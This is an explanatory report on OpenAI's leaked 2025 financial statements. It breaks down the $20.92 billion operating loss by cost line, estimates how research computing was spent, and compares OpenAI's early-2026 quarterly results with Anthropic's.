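# What drove OpenAI's $21 billion operating loss in 2025, according to its leaked financial statements

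## What leaked and how to read an income statement

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In late 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, though a nonprofit still formally controls it. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion and its costs were about $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion, up from $8.78 billion in 2024. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, before interest, revaluations and tax.

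All of these figures come from a leak. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the company does not have to publish accounts. On 9 June 2026 the Associated Press noted in *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) that OpenAI still had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making. A week later the press published two years of its results, with costs split into four broad categories. That breakdown is the best available evidence on what drove the loss, but it is coarse, and much of the argument about causes since then has relied on outside estimates and unnamed insiders.

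### The leak and its confirmation

On 15 June 2026, the independent journalist Ed Zitron published the figures in his newsletter article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The article lists revenue, the four cost lines and the operating loss for both years. It also includes some numbers from elsewhere in the accounts, such as OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and its year-end assets of just over $50 billion, almost half of them cash. Zitron wrote that he had viewed audited financial documents, but he did not post them. He kept his commentary short, saying the figures were clear without it, and promised more detailed reporting once he had worked through the documents.

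Zitron had also shared the numbers with the Financial Times. Its article, *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, reported that people familiar with the matter had confirmed them and that OpenAI declined to comment. Edwards (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, wrote that both Zitron and the newspaper had obtained copies of the statements, but the Financial Times does not claim to have copies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), published on 16 June, also describes numbers shared by a journalist and confirmed by unnamed people. The public record therefore consists of one journalist's description of the documents and confirmation of his figures by an unknown number of insiders.

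The newspaper's article confirms revenue of about $13 billion, total spending of $34 billion, research and development of about $19 billion, and sales and marketing of nearly $6 billion, but it groups the remaining spending as "other costs". The separate figures for cost of revenue and for general and administrative expenses therefore depend on Zitron's reading. The article better supports their sum, since subtracting research and development and sales and marketing from total spending leaves about $9 billion, and Zitron's two lines add up to $9.07 billion.

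The leaked figures are very probably genuine. The cost lines add up to the reported totals in both years, allowing for rounding. Annual revenue of $13.07 billion also fits the growth that the Financial Times describes, from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month a year later. One of the newspaper's sources also offered an explanation of why the final loss was so large, which would be strange if the accounts were invented. Some caution is still fair, and Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on leaked numbers she had not seen herself.

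### What an auditor vouches for

Zitron and the Financial Times both call the figures audited. A company's management prepares its financial statements, and an independent accounting firm then examines them. The auditor tests samples of contracts and invoices rather than rechecking every transaction, confirms balances with banks and other outside parties, and looks at management's estimates. It then gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules.

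"Material" means large enough to influence someone relying on the statements. Auditors choose the threshold by judgment and usually don't disclose it. A common rule of thumb is half a percent to one percent of revenue or of total costs, which for OpenAI in 2025 would be between $65 million and $340 million. An error of that size would be small relative to the $20.92 billion loss, but it could matter more for the smallest line, general and administrative, at $1.57 billion.

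An auditor does not judge whether a company's spending was wise or whether the business will ever make a profit, but must flag substantial doubt about its survival over roughly the next year. Accounting rules also allow more than one way to sort costs into lines. If an engineer spends half the week on a new model and half keeping ChatGPT running, management needs a policy for dividing that salary, and another company might reasonably divide it differently. The auditor checks that the rules permit the policy and that the company has applied it consistently. Companies normally describe such policies in the notes to the accounts. Zitron names the four cost lines without giving OpenAI's definitions, so the descriptions below follow general accounting practice and what outsiders know of the business.

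The auditor's opinion also applies to the documents, not to anyone's transcription of them. Readers have only Zitron's care and the Financial Times' sources as evidence that the published numbers match the documents.

### From revenue to the operating loss

An income statement covers a period, here a calendar year, and reads from top to bottom. It starts with what the company earned, subtracts costs line by line, and arrives at a profit or a loss. These are the figures that Zitron reported:

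| Billions of US dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.907 | 1.57 |
| Total costs and expenses | 12.48 | about 34 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

*Revenue* is what customers owe for the service they received during the year, which can differ from the cash OpenAI collected. If a customer pays $240 in December for a twelve-month subscription, OpenAI records $20 of revenue that year and the other $220 the next. OpenAI's revenue comes mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses that build on its models. Money from investors is not revenue.

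*Cost of revenue* is the direct cost of delivering the product, such as steel and factory wages for a carmaker. For OpenAI it is mainly the computing used to answer users' requests, so it tends to rise with use.

*Research and development* is the cost of creating and improving models and products. It includes the computing used to build new models, the experiments that precede them, and the pay of research staff. US accounting rules generally require a company to record research costs as expenses when it incurs them, even if the resulting model will earn money for years. A lab preparing next year's model therefore reports the expense this year and any income later.

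*Sales and marketing* covers spending on winning and keeping customers through advertising, sales teams and promotions. *General and administrative* covers spending on running the company itself, such as its legal, finance and management staff.

Subtracting all four lines from revenue gives the operating loss. The statement then adjusts for interest, changes in the value of certain investor rights, and the share of the loss that falls to other owners, to reach a net loss attributable to OpenAI of $38.53 billion. The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline refers to the increase in this net loss from $5.09 billion in 2024, while the operating loss grew much more slowly.

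When reading the table, it helps to distinguish losses from costs. OpenAI spent $3.37 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. Edwards reported spending of $2.37 and $1.60, but those figures are the operating loss per dollar of revenue, so they understate spending by one dollar for each dollar earned. Edwards is right about the direction, since the loss shrank relative to revenue even though it more than doubled in dollars.

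The other habit is to remember that some costs involve no cash payment. When OpenAI pays employees partly in shares, it records an expense but spends no cash. The same is true when it uses computing credits that Microsoft supplied as part of its investment. The four lines combine these costs with ordinary bills, which is one reason people also cite a much smaller loss of $8 billion for the same year.

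### Compute, training and inference

Three technical terms link the cost lines to what OpenAI does. *Compute* is processing power for AI, supplied by large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI rents most of it from cloud companies. *Training* is the computation that creates or improves a model. The model processes enormous amounts of text and other data, or attempts practice tasks, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. *Inference* is the computation a finished model does each time it answers a request.

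A company decides in advance how much to spend on training a model, and that cost is the same whether a thousand people or a billion use it. The cost of inference grows with the number of users and how much compute each request requires.

Roughly speaking, training belongs under research and development, and inference for customers belongs under cost of revenue. But researchers also run inference, for instance to test a model or generate training data, and that computing would normally count as research. Companies also have some choice about where to record the cost of serving free users. Zitron writes that OpenAI's research and development payments to Microsoft most likely refer to training, but he presents this as his belief, not as something the documents state.

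The subheading of the Financial Times article attributes OpenAI's mounting costs to model development, infrastructure and rapid expansion. Model development corresponds fairly well to the research and development line in the statements, but no line is called "infrastructure". Expansion is a vaguer term that could include sales and marketing, the cost of serving more users, and new staff almost anywhere in the company.

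An income statement of this kind sorts costs by purpose, and infrastructure serves several purposes. A company that builds its own data centre records the spending as capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets it owns, and spreads the cost over later years. OpenAI did little of this. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, put its capital expenditure at $46 million a quarter, with no debt. At that rate, a full year would total $184 million, about half a percent of the costs in the 2025 statement. Rent for a cloud company's chips goes straight into the year's costs, under whichever line matches their use. So infrastructure was a very large expense for OpenAI, but adding it to model development as a separate cause would count the cost of many of the same chips twice.

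### The status of the IPO filing

OpenAI may eventually publish these accounts itself. On 8 June 2026, a week before the leak, it announced that it had confidentially filed a form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A company must file an S-1 before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The form contains the prospectus for investors, with audited financial statements. A confidential filing lets the SEC begin its review while the finances stay private, as Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* explains. OpenAI said at the time that it had not decided when to list and that it might be a while.

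In June some insiders and investors expected a listing as early as the autumn, according to the Financial Times. On 19 August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, citing public concern about AI safety and calling it an "ill-advised moment" to list (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company would be ready in 2027. OpenAI was also seeking about $30 billion from private investors, partly in case the listing is delayed again (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

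As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not made its S-1 public, so the leaked figures could not be checked against an official version. Its rival Anthropic, which announced its own confidential filing on 1 June, published its S-1 on 26 October. Two days later, Forlini (2026) could still only discuss what OpenAI's numbers would probably look like in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*.

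A public S-1 would settle several points that the leak leaves open. It would normally include the full 2025 statements, with notes on what each cost line contains, and OpenAI would be legally liable for material misstatements in it. The SEC's review can also lead a company to change how it classifies or explains its costs, so the split between the lines could shift even if the total stayed the same. But the SEC does not certify the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

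## How the cost lines add up to the loss and how fast each grew

Research and development was OpenAI's largest cost line in both 2024 and 2025, and it accounts for slightly more than half of the increase in costs between the two years. Sales and marketing grew much faster in percentage terms but started from a small base. Both facts follow from the figures that Zitron published, using three formulas:

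- Share of costs = cost line ÷ total costs
- Growth = (2025 amount ÷ 2024 amount) − 1
- Share of the increase = increase in the cost line ÷ increase in total costs

Research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, up 146% from $7.81 billion. It made up 56% of total costs, which were $33.98 billion when the four lines are added together and which Zitron gives as $34 billion. Total costs rose by $21.50 billion, and research and development accounted for $11.37 billion of that increase, or 53%.

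| Cost line | Share of 2024 costs | Share of 2025 costs | Growth | Increase ($bn) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 63% | 56% | +146% | 11.37 | 53% |
| Cost of revenue | 21% | 22% | +183% | 4.85 | 23% |
| Sales and marketing | 9% | 17% | +416% | 4.62 | 21% |
| General and administrative | 7% | 5% | +73% | 0.66 | 3% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | +172% | 21.50 | 100% |

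Each line's contribution to total cost growth is its starting share of costs multiplied by its own growth rate. Research and development began at 63% of costs and grew 146%, so it contributed about 91 of the 172 percentage points by which total costs grew. Sales and marketing more than quintupled, but it began at only 9% of costs, so it contributed 37 points, slightly less than the 39 from cost of revenue.

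Research and development accounted for most of the new spending, but its share of total costs fell from 63% to 56% because it grew more slowly than costs overall. Sales and marketing's share nearly doubled, while cost of revenue stayed at a little over a fifth of the total.

The rounded amounts that the Financial Times confirmed give almost the same 2025 shares, 56% for research and development and just under 18% for sales and marketing. The other two rows are less certain because they use only Zitron's figures.

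### Why the loss grew although revenue grew faster than costs

OpenAI's revenue grew 253% in 2025 and its costs grew 172%, but its operating loss still rose by $12.1 billion because costs started from a much higher level. In 2024, costs were $12.48 billion, about 3.4 times revenue of $3.70 billion, so each percentage point of growth in costs added about 3.4 times as many dollars as a percentage point of growth in revenue.

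Change in loss = (2024 costs × cost growth) − (2024 revenue × revenue growth)

With OpenAI's figures, that is (12.48 × 1.72) − (3.70 × 2.53), or $21.5 billion of added costs minus $9.4 billion of added revenue.

To keep the loss at its 2024 level, revenue needed to grow by as many dollars as costs did. It would have had to rise about 581%, to $25.2 billion, nearly twice OpenAI's actual revenue.

For each extra dollar of revenue in 2025, OpenAI took on $2.29 of extra costs: $1.21 of research and development, 52 cents of cost of revenue, 49 cents of sales and marketing, and 7 cents of administration. The loss grew because the extra costs exceeded the extra revenue, but average spending per dollar of revenue fell because $2.29 is less than the $3.37 that OpenAI spent per dollar of revenue in 2024.

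For each additional dollar of revenue in 2025, OpenAI spent 52 cents more on the direct cost of serving customers, which left about 48 cents. The increase in sales and marketing, at 49 cents per additional dollar, used up all of that. OpenAI therefore had to fund the whole $11.37 billion increase in research spending from other sources.

OpenAI met its 2025 revenue target, so weak sales do not explain the operating loss. *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2025) put the full-year target at $13 billion, which OpenAI met almost exactly. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) mentions a lower internal target of $10 billion.

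### What the loss would have been under other assumptions

One way to test how much each line of the income statement matters is to change only that line and recalculate the loss.

| Assumption about 2025 | Operating loss ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Actual result | 20.9 |
| Sales and marketing stays at its 2024 level | 16.3 |
| Research and development stays at its 2024 level | 9.6 |
| No research and development at all | 1.7 |
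| All costs grow as fast as revenue | 31.0 |

If research and development spending had stayed at $7.81 billion, the loss would have been about $9.6 billion, slightly above 2024's $8.78 billion. By this measure, the growth in research and development accounts for about 94% of the growth in the loss. The other $0.8 billion came from the remaining three cost lines, which together rose by $10.1 billion, slightly more than revenue did.

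Without research and development spending, OpenAI would still have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025. Revenue exceeded the cost of revenue by $5.57 billion, but sales, marketing and administration cost $7.30 billion. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* compares the resulting gross margin of 43% with 28% a year earlier. The same calculation for 2024 gives a loss of just under $1 billion, so the shortfall grew in dollars but halved relative to revenue, from 26 cents per dollar to 13. A 30% cut in sales and marketing would have closed the 2025 shortfall if sales had held up.

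All of these calculations hold revenue constant. Edwards argues that research would be the hardest thing for OpenAI to cut, since AI companies keep their customers only by offering the best models. A company that stopped all research in January might look nearly profitable in December and lose its customers the following year. The $1.7 billion figure is useful for understanding the accounts, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI would earn without research.

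The last row of the table shows what would have happened if every cost had grown 253%, the same rate as revenue. OpenAI's loss would have been about $31 billion, or about $10 billion more than it actually was. Research and development added the most dollars to the loss, but it also did the most to reduce the loss relative to revenue, because it grew more slowly than revenue and accounts for $8.4 billion of the difference. Cost of revenue accounts for another $1.9 billion and administration for $1.6 billion. Sales and marketing partly offset these savings because it grew faster than revenue and was $1.8 billion higher than it would have been at revenue's pace.

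The accounts do not show what percentage of the loss research caused, because revenue covers part of the costs and an income statement does not assign it to particular lines. If revenue is spread over all costs in proportion to their size, research and development accounts for 56% of the loss, or $11.8 billion. If revenue is applied to all the other costs first, the share rises to 92%, because research and development cost nearly as much as the whole loss. On that second basis, cost of revenue would be 36% of the loss, sales and marketing 27% and administration 8%, so the four shares would add up to well over 100%. The 56% better describes where the money went. The 92% measures only how much of the loss would disappear if research cost nothing and sales stayed the same.

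### Spending and loss per dollar of revenue

Comparing OpenAI's finances across years requires some measure that allows for its growth, and news coverage of the leak often used dollars per dollar of revenue. There are two such measures, and they always differ by exactly one dollar:

- Spending per dollar of revenue = total costs ÷ revenue
- Loss per dollar of revenue = operating loss ÷ revenue = spending per dollar of revenue − 1

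For each dollar of revenue, OpenAI's spending fell from $3.37 in 2024 to $2.60 in 2025, and its loss fell from $2.37 to $1.60. Edwards confused the two measures, as did The Deep Dive (2026), which wrote that OpenAI spent $2.37 to generate each dollar of revenue in 2024. If OpenAI had spent only $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025, it would have lost 60 cents per dollar, or about $7.8 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, instead of the $20.92 billion it actually lost.

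The error matters most in comparisons with OpenAI's plans. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, based on documents that the Wall Street Journal had obtained, that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion that year against $13 billion in sales, which Fortune correctly calculated as $1.69 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI actually spent $2.60 per dollar of revenue, and its total costs were about $12 billion higher than planned. The mistaken figure of $1.60 would suggest that it had spent slightly less than planned.

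Much of that $12 billion may reflect a difference in what the plan counted rather than overspending. Reuters reported that OpenAI aimed to limit its cash burn that year to $8.5 billion, which is close to the planned loss of $9 billion. The plan therefore probably measured cash spending and left out costs such as stock pay, which the audited statements include.

Dividing each cost line by revenue shows which costs account for the fall from $3.37 to $2.60 per dollar of revenue. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

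| Dollars per dollar of revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 2.11 | 1.47 | −0.64 |
| Cost of revenue | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.14 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.30 | 0.44 | +0.14 |
| General and administrative | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Total | 3.37 | 2.60 | −0.77 |

Most of the gain came from research and development spending growing more slowly than revenue. Serving customers also cost 14 cents less per dollar of revenue, but the rise in sales and marketing costs cancelled that out. Research and development alone still cost $1.47 per dollar of revenue.

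### The first and second halves of 2025

Annual totals don't show how quickly costs rose during the year. In autumn 2025, the technology news site The Information reported OpenAI's results for January to June, based on disclosures to shareholders. Revenue was about $4.3 billion, and research and development cost $6.7 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* quotes two more figures from that reporting, $2 billion for sales and marketing and "more than $2.5 billion" for cost of revenue. Digitimes' *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25* gives an operating loss of $7.8 billion, which implies total costs of $12.1 billion. Subtracting these amounts from the leaked annual figures gives an estimate for July to December.

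| Billions of US dollars | First half | Second half (derived) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.3 | 8.8 | +104% |
| Research and development | 6.7 | 12.5 | +86% |
| Cost of revenue | over 2.5 | up to 5.0 | about +100% |
| Sales and marketing | 2.0 | 3.7 | +87% |
| Total costs | 12.1 | 21.9 | +81% |
| Operating loss | 7.8 | 13.1 | +68% |

Close to two-thirds of the year's loss fell in the second half. From the first half to the second, as from 2024 to 2025, revenue grew faster than costs but the loss still increased. Spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $2.81 in the first half to $2.50 in the second. Research and development costs rose by $5.8 billion between the halves, again more than any other cost line.

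These second-half figures are less reliable than the annual ones. The Information's first-half numbers are rounded, and any error in them creates an equal and opposite error in the second-half figures. For example, if sales and marketing cost $2.2 billion in the first half, it cost $3.5 billion in the second. OpenAI may also have categorized its costs differently in a mid-year report to shareholders than in its audited statements.

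The administration figures, which the table leaves out, suggest one of these problems. Subtracting the three known lines from $12.1 billion leaves about $0.9 billion for administration in the first half. The full-year figure was $1.57 billion, which leaves only about $0.7 billion for the second half. Administrative costs could have fallen while every other line nearly doubled, but more likely some of the $0.9 billion belongs in another line. Cost of revenue is an obvious candidate because its reported figure was only a minimum. Moving a few hundred million dollars between lines would not change the overall pattern.

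Later revenue figures support the derived total of $8.8 billion. Before he obtained the statements, Zitron doubted that OpenAI's 2025 revenue would reach $13 billion and estimated that it was about $8 billion by the end of September. If that estimate was right, OpenAI needed about $5.1 billion in revenue in the last three months of the year to reach the leaked total. Its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was $5.7 billion, so there is no suspicious jump.

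In the same article, Zitron used Microsoft's disclosures to put OpenAI's loss from July to September 2025 at $12 billion, and asked how the company could have spent more than $15 billion in three months. The annual statements suggest it did not. If the whole $12 billion had been an operating loss, only about $1 billion of the year's operating loss would be left for October to December, when OpenAI was still expanding quickly. Much of the $12 billion probably came from items outside the operating loss, such as changes in the value of investors' rights.

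### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was about $35 billion, two-thirds more than in all of 2025. The 2026 figures come from press reports on what OpenAI told its investors. These reports use both operating loss and *adjusted* operating loss, which excludes certain costs, mainly stock-based compensation (pay in shares). Comparing an adjusted loss fairly with the 2025 statements requires adding those costs back.

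| Billions of US dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| Stock-based compensation | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| Total costs | 15.0 | 19.0 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.63 | $2.84 | $2.35 | $2.57 |

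The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a first-quarter operating loss of $9.3 billion and stock pay of just over $2.3 billion. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, Zitron calculated the adjusted loss from a reported margin of −122%. The adjusted loss and stock pay add up almost exactly to the full operating loss, so anything else excluded from the adjusted loss must have been small.

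Outlook Business and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) report a second-quarter loss of $12.3 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports the adjusted loss for that quarter. The difference between the two losses is the $2.2 billion of stock pay.

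For the third quarter, the press has reported only the adjusted loss, $10.9 billion. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites the Journal's reporting that stock pay had reached $2.6 billion. Adding the two gives a full operating loss of about $13.5 billion, if OpenAI excluded no other large costs from the adjusted figure. Total costs in each column are revenue plus the operating loss.

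The second quarter was the weakest of the three. Revenue rose $1 billion from the previous quarter while costs rose $4 billion, so OpenAI spent more per dollar of revenue than in either half of 2025. Outlook Business mentions the cost of subsidising free ChatGPT users and price cuts on two newer models.

Revenue jumped by almost 50% in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the increase to demand for newer models and business products. Costs rose by $4.5 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, a much better ratio than in the spring, but the loss still increased. Dina reports that Bloomberg counts price cuts among the reasons for the recovery. Lower prices reduce what OpenAI earns on each request but can still raise revenue if usage grows enough, so price cuts could have hurt one quarter and helped the next.

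EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports that the adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. With stock pay included, the loss fell from $1.84 to $1.35. These higher figures are comparable with the $1.60 loss per dollar in 2025, while the adjusted ones make the improvement look larger than it was. Over the nine months as a whole, OpenAI spent $2.57 per dollar of revenue, barely less than the $2.60 it spent in 2025.

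Press reports on 2026 give little detail on individual cost lines. The Decoder reports a gross margin of 39% for the first quarter, which implies a cost of revenue of about $3.5 billion and leaves $11.5 billion for research, sales and administration. Cost of revenue would then be 23% of total costs, close to its 22% share in 2025. The comparison is loose, since The Decoder describes 39% as a rise from 33%, while the 2025 statements show a margin of 43%. OpenAI may have calculated the quarterly figure differently. Without a figure for research and development, it is impossible to tell whether that line still accounts for most of the growth in costs.

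OpenAI burned $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026 (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*), well under half of its operating loss for the same months. The company had forecast a cash burn of $25 billion for the full year and $57 billion for 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), so it expected the pace to increase sharply.

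In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $1.03 per dollar of revenue, compared with $2.35 for OpenAI. Part of the difference is due to accounting. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Counting such sales in full adds the same amount to revenue and costs, which brings the ratio closer to one without changing the loss in dollars. The accounting difference therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI lost about $13 billion more than Anthropic that quarter.

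## Research and development: $19.2 billion

The leaked figures break down OpenAI's research and development expense only by who received the money. According to Zitron, $10.59 billion of the $19.18 billion, or 55%, went to Microsoft. The remaining $8.59 billion covers everything else OpenAI counts as research, including its own researchers' pay.

Zitron infers that the Microsoft part was the cost of training. He is probably right that most of it paid for computing, because Microsoft mainly rents data centres to OpenAI, at a total cost of $17.2 billion across all four lines in 2025. But "training" can suggest a single enormous run that produces a famous model, and outside estimates indicate that such runs use only a small part of a lab's research computing.

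### What research computing pays for

Work on a new model begins with small experiments. Researchers train miniature models to compare, say, two ways of filtering web text, and drop the one that does worse. Each experiment costs little, but a large lab runs them constantly, and many yield no improvement.

Ideas that work in small tests go into larger trial runs, often called derisking runs. A change that improves a small model may not help a big one, or may make its training unstable, so the team repeats the test at several sizes before committing tens of thousands of chips to the full training run.

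Researchers also use existing models to produce training data, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems, and throw out the bad examples.

The final training run comes next and produces the model that the company intends to release. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months.

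After this first training, the lab usually applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for this by assuming that chips run further below their peak speed during reinforcement learning than during the first training. Their formula shows why that raises the bill:

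Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the lab achieves. A training run of 20 trillion trillion operations is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. On chips with a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, at $2 per chip per hour, that run costs about $37 million at 30% utilisation and $112 million at 10%.

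Some models go through all of these stages and never reach the public. Their cost remains in the research line all the same.

### How OpenAI used its research computing in 2024

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 computing costs is the best public estimate of how these uses compare in size. It starts from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. The research figure was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full amount incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. It combined training and research into a single figure of $5 billion because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes between them.

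Epoch AI then estimated how much of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between about spring 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3 per chip. The middle of its ranges gives about $400 million. For the other models, it estimated the number of computing operations and converted that to dollars. AIgazine's summary of the results puts the combined cost of those other models at $80 million.

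| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | 0.4 |
| Final runs of other released models | 0.08 |
| Experiments, other research and unreleased models | 4.5 |
| Total research and development computing | 5.0 |
| Inference | 1.8 |

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models used 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

The exact percentage is uncertain, but final runs account for a minority of the spending even under fairly unfavorable assumptions. If GPT-4.5 cost almost $1.2 billion, which combines the highest values in Epoch AI's ranges, final runs would take about a quarter of the $5 billion. If the $1 billion for research computing needed no adjustment, the total would fall to $4 billion and the share of final runs would rise to only 12%. The underlying documents also include forecasts for the last quarter of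 2024, so the totals could be somewhat too high or too low.

The other 90%, or $4.5 billion, covers more than experiments. It includes models that OpenAI trained but had not released by March 2025, and some of that work may have contributed to later products. AIgazine concludes that over 70% of OpenAI's computing budget went to experimentation, but that figure counts the whole $5 billion, including final training runs.

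Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over the periods studied, final runs took about 23% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. Both budgets were a tiny fraction of OpenAI's, so the pattern isn't limited to very large labs. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the cost, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

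Epoch AI appears not to have published the same breakdown for 2025. If the whole Microsoft payment was for computing, final training runs would have cost about $1 billion that year at the 2024 share of 10% of research computing, or $2.4 billion at MiniMax's 23%. Either amount would be a small part of the $19.18 billion research and development expense. The main reason the 2024 share may not carry over is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed that this stage added between 1% and 30% to the computing used for the original model in OpenAI's reasoning models of that period, but labs could have expanded it a great deal since then.

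### Where the other $8.6 billion may have gone

The payments outside Microsoft probably account for about half of the growth in research spending. OpenAI used Microsoft's data centres for its training and research in 2024, so Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion is a rough guide to Microsoft's share of that year's $7.81 billion total. That leaves $2.8 billion for everything else. By this estimate, computing from Microsoft rose by roughly $5.6 billion in 2025 and the rest by $5.8 billion. The calculation mixes audited figures with an estimate, but it suggests that a larger computing bill was only part of the reason research became so expensive.

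Zitron does not break down the $8.59 billion that did not go to Microsoft. The most detailed outside estimate of OpenAI's research and development spending is in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which Epoch AI published in January and revised in March, before the leak. It puts the 2025 total at about $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for AI computing and $0.6 billion for other computing costs such as networking. The remaining items in the estimate are possible uses of the $8.59 billion.

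| Possible use of the $8.6 billion | Estimate ($bn) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 4.6 | Press reports document large stock awards; the share for research is a guess |
| Data | 1.0 | Outside estimate |
| Offices and administration for research | 0.4 | Outside estimate |
| Other cloud suppliers | unknown | The suppliers are known, their 2025 research bills are not |
| Product and hardware development | unknown | Some projects are known, their costs are not |
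| Remainder after the three estimates | 2.6 | Subtraction |

Research staff probably account for the largest part. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI's First Half Results*, reported from shareholder disclosures that stock payments to employees were among the company's largest expenses in early 2025. Sevilla and colleagues added salaries averaging $310,000, based on US visa filings, and 40% for benefits to $6 billion in stock awards for the year. They assigned 60% of the total to research only because about 60% of OpenAI's computing went there. If the true share was 80%, research staff cost about $6.1 billion instead of $4.6 billion.

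Competition for researchers probably raised this cost. Meta hired several people away from OpenAI in the summer of 2025 for its new superintelligence lab, and the Financial Times lists recruiting top researchers among OpenAI's lavish expenses. No published figure separates the effect of this competition on 2025 costs from that of ordinary growth in the workforce, which rose from about 3,000 people in mid-2025 to 4,000 at the end of the year. Sevilla and colleagues think it debatable whether pay will stay this high as the industry matures.

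Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* names Oracle and CoreWeave alongside Microsoft as OpenAI's main cloud suppliers in 2026. Any research computing that OpenAI rented from Oracle or CoreWeave in 2025 would belong in the $8.6 billion, but any estimate of the amount would be a guess.

The $1 billion estimate for data includes payments to human experts who write and grade examples for the models, and spending on reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a practice setting, such as a copy of an office program with a list of jobs, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

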